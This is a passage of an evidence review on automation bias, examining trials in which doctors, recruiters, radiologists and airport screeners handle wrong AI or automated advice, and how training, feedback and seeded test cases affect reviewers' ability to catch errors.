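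These results cast doubt on a more hopeful 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning was part of the reason. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, including a replication, and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only as long as people know things the model does not.

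### Watching a system fail more or less often

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. They randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

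Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. This agrees with the simulator studies, in which failures lowered trust. But people adjusted only slightly. If the success rates they had seen carried over to the new tasks, the chance to use the tool fell in value from 45 cents to 35 and then 25, a drop of 20 cents, while bids dropped by only six. However, participants had to write their own descriptions in the second part and may have doubted their ability to do it well.

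The bids did not differ significantly according to whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams. Ideally, a reviewer would learn from such a demonstration where the tool fails as well as how often. Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether they could spot its errors, so their experiment does not show whether a similar demonstration would improve review.

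### From online participants to an office

People paid for small online tasks may check less carefully than people doing their own job. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared Prolific participants with tutors on decisions about tutoring. When the system gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the Prolific participants were wrong 76% of the time and the tutors 66%. Online samples may overstate over-reliance somewhat, but the tutors were also wrong most of the time. When the suggestions came with written explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly.

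How participants are paid also affects how they use AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, found that changing the incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate, without any training. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment found no effect from telling people about a bonus, but that bonus depended on whether a language model did better after imitating their questions, not on their own answers. Officers have different incentives from these participants, so a course that worked online may have less effect if their agency judges them by how many files they close.

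Errors were also far more frequent in these experiments than in most offices. The systems were wrong on 21% to 53% of cases, except in the demonstration, where the system failed once in ten. This difference matters especially for rules that tell people when to use or ignore a system. Suppose again that officers working alone are right on 85 of 100 job-changers' files, but that the system is now right on 90. Even if these files are still the system's weakest area, officers who learned to ignore it there would make 15 errors instead of the system's ten. To combine the system's strengths with their own, they would need to learn how to check its recommendations against the payslips. Mozannar and colleagues included this third option in their theory but left it for future work, so their course taught only when to use the system and when to ignore it.

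Mozannar's two teams, as well as He and colleagues, tested people soon after training, on 20 cases or fewer. None called participants back later, as researchers did in one of the simulator experiments, a week after training. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

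If a software update corrects the errors on job-changers' files but introduces new ones on seasonal workers' files, officers who still follow the old rule will check the wrong files. The agency would have to collect new cases with known answers, find the new weak areas and train its officers again.

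## Trials with doctors and recruiters

Doctors and recruiters who get advice from AI have years of practice at the task, unlike most online participants. Some doctors have also taken courses on AI that last days instead of minutes. A group in Pakistan has run three randomised trials with such doctors, one of which tests whether the doctors still follow wrong advice.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

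*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Besides their usual reference sources, they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received unmodified ones.

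Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers could earn points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Clean advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
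| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with error-free advice, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. The effect was probably larger still among people who read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

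The 14 points may combine two effects, however. Flawed advice can mislead physicians who would have been right on their own, and it can fail to correct mistakes that good advice would have corrected. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group working without ChatGPT. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students that included a comparison group given no explanations. Misleading AI explanations made students less accurate than that group, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit.

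Wrong information from any source might have this effect. Qazi and colleagues did not test whether a faulty textbook or a mistaken colleague would have misled the same physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which supports this possibility.

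The objection is convincing about the cause, but the result is just as worrying for patients. If doctors have trouble weighing advice in general, a course that teaches how language models work addresses only part of the problem. Practice in checking recommendations from any source against the patient's own findings might help more.

### Trained physicians with and without AI

The same group had already tested whether trained physicians benefit from a language model at all. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took an AI course and then diagnosed up to six cases. Half the physicians used GPT-4o, and half used conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes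 per case.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to a statement by LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi and two of the other researchers work. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Physicians who recognised such cases and relied on the model for the rest would have outscored it.

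Physicians in both groups had taken the course, which according to LUMS lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The 27.5-point difference therefore measures the effect of access to the model on physicians with this training, and the training might have contributed a great deal to that effect or nothing. The researchers' conclusion that the result underscores a critical need for AI education doesn't follow from this design.

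Comparing the Pakistani trial with an American one can't show what the training added, because the two trials differ in too many other ways. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* tested 50 American physicians and found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The American physicians had much less room to improve than those in Pakistan, who scored about 43% without a model. The trials also used different models.

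### No untrained comparison group

To measure the course's effect on automation bias, Qazi and colleagues would have needed two more groups of physicians, both untrained, with one given error-free advice and the other flawed advice. The course would have halved the damage if the errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points on average, and made no difference if they had lowered them by 14. The untrained group with error-free advice would also have shown whether the course reduced the damage by making physicians distrust everything the model recommends, in which case trained physicians would have done worse than untrained ones when the advice was right.

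Such a trial with 88 physicians in four groups of 22, and the same precision as the original trial, would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 12 points. Researchers would need roughly 470 physicians to detect a benefit of 5 points.

As of December 2026, however, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to AI training or no training and then measured how well they handled wrong advice. Sánchez searched four databases for the review and found only one trial of physicians trained in AI literacy, the one with planted errors. The review classes its result as a signal because the trial had no untrained group. The result shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training do not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, if at all.

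The trial closest to a comparison with untrained people tested a warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 fourth-year medical students judged three cases and received feedback attributed to ChatGPT, with or without a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The notice did not meaningfully change their diagnoses, according to a summary of the trial in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*. The students gave the advice unusually little weight to begin with, so there may have been little trust for the notice to reduce. The researchers also wrote each case to fit two diagnoses, so the trial tested how far the students followed advice, not whether they could spot an error.

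Evaluations of actual courses often measure confidence, which is easier to measure than skill at finding mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital residents prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared the answers and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% of the 53 residents surveyed beforehand to 79.5% of the 44 surveyed afterwards. The share who worried about inaccurate predictions also rose. Nobody tested whether the residents had become better at finding mistakes, and reviewers who gain confidence without gaining skill could perform worse.

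Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. The students apparently noticed that the AI had influenced them but could not reliably tell whether it had helped.

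All the students had attended the lecture, so this exercise doesn't show what effect the lecture had. Weaker students gained most, which may partly be luck. Still, 26 students, more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed, became less accurate despite having recently learned about the limits of AI.

### Traffic lights and citations

The Lahore researchers' third trial again used trained physicians but changed what they saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw a two-part nudge, a prompt meant to steer their attention without restricting their choice. It showed ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical questions, along with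 a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers set the light by averaging three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The models came from different companies. A red light meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, an orange light that it was above that figure but below 100%, and a green light that all three ratings were 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

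Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is the only one of these trials that tests a remedy for automation bias in trained physicians against a fair comparison group. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the published result averages cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. It also does not show which part of the nudge worked.

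The coloured light is the more promising part because it flags particular cases, but it depends on other models detecting the error. The researchers had inserted these errors by hand, and one of the three judges was a version of the model that wrote the original advice. When an error comes from ChatGPT itself, all three judges may share it, and the physician would then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis.

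Citations seem to have misled physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The physicians answered questions alone and then again with a language model's help. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time overall, 92% when the advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. Citations also made physicians more likely to adopt correct advice when they had been wrong (77% of the time with a citation, compared with 34% without one).

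The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citation more favorably. The rates for wrong advice are also imprecise, since even the overall figure of 64.6% has a 95% interval from 51% to 78%. Still, many courses teach people to look for a source, and this result suggests that finding one can lead them to stop checking.

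### How far experience protects

Long practice is also a kind of training, and its effect is easier to study because hospitals already employ both experienced and inexperienced people. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes in detail, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the scale they use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

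| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience clearly helped, mostly in the most experienced group, but even those readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right (first column), the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who looked only at ordinary results would hardly notice the difference between them. If the system were wrong in 2% of cases, the inexperienced readers would be right 78.5% of the time overall and the very experienced ones 81.6%. A course that taught novices to resist wrong advice as well as the experts do would raise their overall accuracy by only about half a point.

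The drops in the mammogram experiment are probably larger than they would be in real screening, because the system was fictitious, it was wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient depended on the answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. These effects are much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the pattern is the same.

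Neither comparison shows that more practice would make a given novice as resistant as an expert. Part of the experts' advantage could arise because people who are bad at reading images leave the work, or because screening radiologists receive feedback on cancers they missed. Years of reading mammograms do help radiologists form an independent opinion. An expert who has already seen a suspicious shadow can weigh it against the AI's suggestion, whereas a novice may have no finding of their own to weigh. So training in the underlying task could protect reviewers better than training about AI, though none of these studies compared the two.

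Experts can also miss what an AI fails to flag. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its organisers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors, but professional readers made the same omission error seen in the Berlin simulator.

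The protection may also weaken once a system is in daily use. A Polish study that Sánchez discusses looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres adopted it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before adoption and 22.4% after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall, since the study was not randomised. If the loss of skill is real, reviewers may need to keep practising without the system just to keep the resistance they started with.

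### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The doctors in these trials may have followed wrong advice because they could not see what was wrong with it. Reviewers may also decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied this possibility with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post. The recruiters had to judge candidates by their mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested this ability, so there was a correct answer for every candidate.

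Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker AI, spent less time on each application, and were more likely to simply choose the recommended candidate. Those with the weaker AI also learned to work with it and improved over time.

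A simple model shows how better advice can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter can either follow the AI's signal or make a full check, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of a check subtracts C. The signal gives the probability that the candidate is suitable. If that probability is between C and 1 − C, the recruiter checks. If it is closer to 0 or 1, the risk of a mistake is too small to justify the effort, so the recruiter follows the AI.

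Suppose half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.2. Dell’Acqua's formulas then give these results (rounded):

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter does not check | Wrong decisions by the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 97% | 94% | 1.2% |

The recruiter makes almost three times as many mistakes with the 75% AI as with the 65% AI, because the better signal makes many more checks seem unnecessary. Only a very accurate AI makes up for the skipped checks. The actual number of mistakes would be higher, because real checks are less reliable than in this example. The Berlin students, for instance, opened contradictory readings without taking them in.

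The recruiter in this model skips a check only when it isn't worth the effort to them. This isn't bias, so a lecture on automation bias would change nothing. A course could still help by making checks quicker. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.1, wrong decisions with the 75% AI fall from 4% to 1%. For a benefits officer, halving C might mean learning to find the relevant line on a payslip in one minute instead of two. An employer could get the same result by doubling what a correct decision is worth to the officer, for example through pay or promotion.

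Experience had mixed effects among the recruiters. The more experienced ones drove the results because they were better at thinking independently and improving on the AI's advice. This made them more accurate with the weaker AI, but with the high-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues, because good advice left them less room to improve it and more chance to make it worse. Radiologists' experience protected them against wrong suggestions, but Dratsch's figures cannot show this disadvantage, because all three groups in that experiment did about equally well when the suggestion was right. Teaching reviewers to think independently is therefore worthwhile when the system is mediocre, but may be a mistake when it is excellent.

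The experiment also complicates the Dutch data protection authority's suggestion that reviewers should learn how often the algorithm makes mistakes. All the recruiters knew how good their AI was, and those who knew it was good made less effort. Truthfully telling an officer that the error rate is low may lead them to open fewer payslips. Telling reviewers where the system tends to fail, or flagging doubtful files, does not give them the same reason to check less overall.

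Few employers would buy worse software to keep their staff attentive, because the weaker AI also gives more wrong advice. They could let people practise on a weaker version and then switch to the better one, hoping the habit of checking would last. In Dell'Acqua's model it would not, since people's effort depends only on the AI they are using and how hard it is to check. The students in Berlin kept checking after their trust had recovered from an early failure, which suggests that habit itself has some effect, but those sessions lasted two hours at most.

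## Hidden test cases with feedback, in the laboratory and at airports

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made less effort when they knew their AI was good. A good system's mistakes are also easier to miss, because they are rare and people often overlook things they seldom see. Airport screeners face an extreme version of this problem, since they may look at X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore hide fake weapons in the images and tell screeners when they have found one. Psychologists have tested several versions of these seeded cases in the laboratory.

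*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an artificial baggage search in which people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. A benefits officer whose system gets 20 of 1,000 recommendations wrong is searching for errors at a prevalence of 2%.

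### Stricter judgement, shorter searches and slips of the hand

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert that gives two causes of the effect. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion), and they stop searching sooner. In a benefits office, a reviewer with a stricter criterion would accept a thin explanation for an income gap, and one who stopped searching sooner would close the file after two payslips instead of twelve.

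*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, shows the first cause clearly. In the experiment, ten people searched for tools at three levels of prevalence. The last two columns show sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the group's average rates.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
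| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled although d′ hardly changed. The estimates of d′ are rough because people made so few false alarms (about six at the lowest prevalence), but larger data sets show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true average is probably lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

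Fleck and Mitroff also found that many of the misses were slips by people who had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Another ten people did the same searches but could press a key during the next image to reverse their previous answer. At the lowest prevalence, they missed 27% of the tools before corrections and 10% after, the same as at medium prevalence. A simple remedy for slips is to let officers reopen the file they have just closed. This won't be enough where errors are hard to see, because in later experiments with more difficult searches, people still missed rare targets when they could correct themselves.

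Attention may matter as well. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment that interrupted people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task.

Most attempts to make people search more carefully have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them half the items at a time. Using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at did not even make their searches more thorough. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Results for having two people search the same image are mixed.

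The effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect in every image, and the effect came back when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the suspect was really a target. An officer who had to name the weakest point in every file might similarly find it and then dismiss it.

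All these experiments involve looking for an object in a picture, whereas a benefits officer weighs documents. Matching a face to an identity card is somewhat closer to the officer's work. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy. The opposite can happen when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they start to include items they would previously have left out. An officer who never hears how decisions turned out might therefore begin to object to sound recommendations as the software makes fewer errors.

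### Feedback when almost everything is in order

Feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people learned after each search whether they were right than when they got no feedback. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect no target.

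This supports the earlier worry that outcome feedback on a mostly reliable system may teach reviewers to agree. But the studies being compared also differ in other ways, and their participants got feedback within seconds, not after years. Summaries given after a block of cases did not show the same effect, but all the data on them came from a single publication.

The remedies that work best give people feedback only on extra cases. Many of these cases contain a target, so the feedback makes targets seem common.

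### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in 2007. Only one increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. In that method, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes it, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, and received no feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images were interspersed among these. Half the images in the bursts contained a weapon, and people learned after each image whether they had been right. Their miss rate was then no higher in the ordinary images than in the bursts. However, d′, which measures how well people distinguish images with a weapon from those without, stayed about the same, and the bursts added 400 images to the search.

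The same group then tested a burst on professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave five blocks of simulated bags to 125 American officers who had just finished their training. In the first three blocks and the fifth, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers received feedback on every bag.

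The officers found more of the threats in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, so their recent training had not kept them from missing more threats when threats were rare. When threats became rare again in the fifth block, the officers still did better than in the first three. They were more willing to report a threat, and according to Chen and Howe, their sensitivity had also improved. A study of cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in samples from cervical screening, gave similar results.

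This result is encouraging because the participants were real officers, but the design has limitations. The burst always came fourth, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the fifth block. The frequent threats and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The last block immediately followed the burst, so the experiment also can't show how long the improvement lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen cases, which for a benefits officer might mean a day or two.

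### Telling people they miss more than they do

Another way to change what people expect is to give them false feedback. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) is based on the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This balance is sensible when half the cases contain a target, but when only 2% do, it means missing a large share of the targets. The reviewer in the earlier example, who missed 8 of 20 wrong decisions and wrongly overturned 10 of 980 right ones, is close to such a balance.

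Schwark and colleagues therefore made people believe they were missing more targets than they were. The feedback was mostly accurate, but on 20% of the images without a target it falsely told people that they had missed one. People given this feedback found more targets and made more false alarms. They also earned points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, so the false feedback was not the only influence on their answers.

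Kunar and colleagues removed the points and used mammograms. Sixty people without medical training each searched 500 images, 4% of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. After each of the first four blocks, a third of the participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Another third read that they were doing better than average, and the rest received no feedback. Those who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback but made more false alarms. Their d′ did not differ significantly, and praise had no measurable effect. In a second experiment, participants who were falsely criticized for both misses and false alarms made more false alarms but did not miss fewer cancers.

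So false feedback makes people more suspicious, as a course that only warned them would. An employer who used it would also deceive its staff about their own work, and they would probably stop believing any feedback once they found out. Kunar and colleagues got a similar benefit without deception in another experiment, in which people who had read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers.

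### Single test cases spread through the work

Becker and colleagues tested a method closer to what airports do. They scattered the extra cases, which they called probes, among the ordinary ones instead of putting them in a block. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 ordinary searches, with a T in 10% of them and no feedback, and another with 50 additional searches. For about half the students, these were probes that always contained a T, and after each answer to a probe, a red circle appeared around the T for three seconds. The other students did the 50 searches as a single block, half of them with a T.

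Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with no significant difference between them. False alarms did not rise and stayed below 2.2%. Probes have the practical advantage of letting an employer follow a person's performance through the day.

The next experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets missing from the probes. The researchers had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied how many of the probes contained each letter. Students improved most on a letter that appeared in all the probes. They did not improve at all on a letter that appeared in none, even though they spent longer on each search. The benefit of practice was similarly narrow in the Berlin simulator, so seeded cases, like training examples, need to cover every kind of error.

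Eye tracking suggests that probes help by teaching people where to look. When 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other, 32 students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary searches, compared with 68.0% without probes. They looked first at items that resembled the more common probe, so they less often failed to look at the target at all (12.5% of the time, compared with 17.8%). They did not look at more items before giving up, and the share of targets that they looked at but didn't recognise did not change significantly. Probes may therefore not help an officer who opens the right payslip but fails to see what is wrong with it.

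In the last experiment, about half of the 81 students received no feedback on the probes, which therefore looked like ordinary searches. They too found more of the targets that the probes usually contained, so the probes worked mainly by making these targets seem common. Students who received feedback found 75.1% of all targets, compared with 68.0% for the others, which is partly why Becker and colleagues recommend feedback. But the difference was not significantly larger in the block with probes than in the one without, so the group that received feedback may have included better searchers.

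These experiments used many more test cases than most employers would have the staff time to review. In the first, test cases raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. If a benefits system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the agency would have to add about 307 test cases containing errors to raise the share of wrong cases to 25%, and officers would spend almost a quarter of their time on them.

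### When targets are hard to tell from harmless cases

The students looking for a T almost never reported one that wasn't there. With so few false alarms, Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′, but they think sensitivity probably rose. Chen and Howe used simulated breast screening to study whether test cases also help with less clear-cut errors.

Chen and Howe had in mind an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on test cases. In one condition, pairs of people searched the same images, 4% of which contained a target. In the other, each person searched half as many ordinary images plus many test images, all containing a target, which raised the overall prevalence to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the test images in advance, since a hospital could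 not deceive its radiologists.

With letters as targets, the test images probably increased both hits and false alarms, with weak evidence of better sensitivity. The researchers then used blurred discs, which looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. People again probably found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. However, only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, none of them radiologists, and the researchers compared the method with adding a second reader, so test images could still have a smaller benefit over a single reader.

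A false-alarm rate of 20% is far above the 1.2% at which review broke even in the earlier example. Seeded cases therefore look more promising for errors that reviewers can check against a document, such as a misplaced comma in an income figure, than for judgements about whether a claimant's explanation is credible.

### How threat image projection works

Airports have used seeded cases for many years under the name threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a European airport where it works like this:

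1. The system holds a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, most of them bombs, with each item seen from four angles.
2. As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software sometimes picks one of these images and merges it into the X-ray of the bag at a random position. This happens to 2.9% of bags.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
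4. A message immediately says whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, a colleague searches the bag or tests it for explosives.
5. The system records whether the screener detected the fictional item.

The airport then calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional items they detected. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take more training and pass a test on X-ray images before they can return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Buser and colleagues add that some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

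Like the over-reliance rate, the hit rate ignores false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. Systems that insert complete images of prepared bags, some of them harmless, can measure false alarms too. These systems work only where screeners can't see the actual bags, as with checked luggage. A benefits agency would not have this limitation and could insert test files with correct recommendations as well as files with wrong ones.

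### How many test cases a fair score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional items that 728 screeners at this airport had seen over four years, to find out how reliable the scores were. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences in skill and the rest is chance. The scores reached this level after about 100 items per screener, provided the items were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%.

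That is enough to divide screeners roughly into two groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. How many more items this takes follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability, and k is how many times longer the test becomes. The table applies the formula to the airport and to a benefits officer who decides 4,400 files a year, 3% of them seeded. This assumes that seeded files would distinguish between officers as well as fictional weapons distinguish between screeners.

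| Reliability | Test cases per person | Bags to screen at the airport | Time for the benefits officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 3,400 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 170 | 5,900 | 16 months |
| 0.9 | 390 | 13,300 | 3 years |

The screeners had each seen about 1,650 fictional items on average, so an airport can easily collect enough results to assess individual screeners. A benefits agency that used one quarter's results to choose officers for remedial training would be choosing largely by luck, because it would have too few results for each officer.

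A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In nearly 1,200 tests of 474 screeners, those with better scores were more likely to find the item. Earlier evidence was weaker, as a 2017 study found a correlation of 0.31 between the scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

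### Fakes that screeners recognise

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the merged images from their airport. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the item's position was physically odd, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, the item was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had projected the item onto loose things in a tray, but only 8% when it had projected the item into a bag.

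Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the fictional items. Since unrealistic items should be easier to find, Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would find. It could still rank the screeners correctly, which would fit the results of the covert tests. More seriously, screeners may learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful because most images looked real. They recommend projecting more of the items into bags but keeping some in trays, so that screeners do not stop looking there.

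Officers in a benefits office could recognize fake cases in other ways. An invented claimant would have no earlier correspondence and no record at the tax authority, and nobody would answer if an officer telephoned. The agency could avoid this by using old cases with known answers and changing the names and dates. It would also need a way to stop a seeded case before a payment demand went out, which is the equivalent of showing the screener the bag again.

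### Keeping attention, teaching and scoring

An employer might use hidden test cases to keep reviewers attentive, teach them or score them. Each purpose calls for a different design, and the evidence for each differs.

Hidden test cases keep people attentive only if they make errors seem common. The laboratory experiments show that this works for the kinds of error people are tested on, and the results from the American officers show that it can work for professionals, at least briefly. But while the remedy was in use in these experiments, a quarter to half of cases contained a target, whereas airports project threats onto only 1% to 4% of bags. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, each percentage point of prevalence changed the criterion by about 0.05 standard deviations. At that rate, raising the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 5% would reduce a shift of 1.8 standard deviations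 by less than a tenth.

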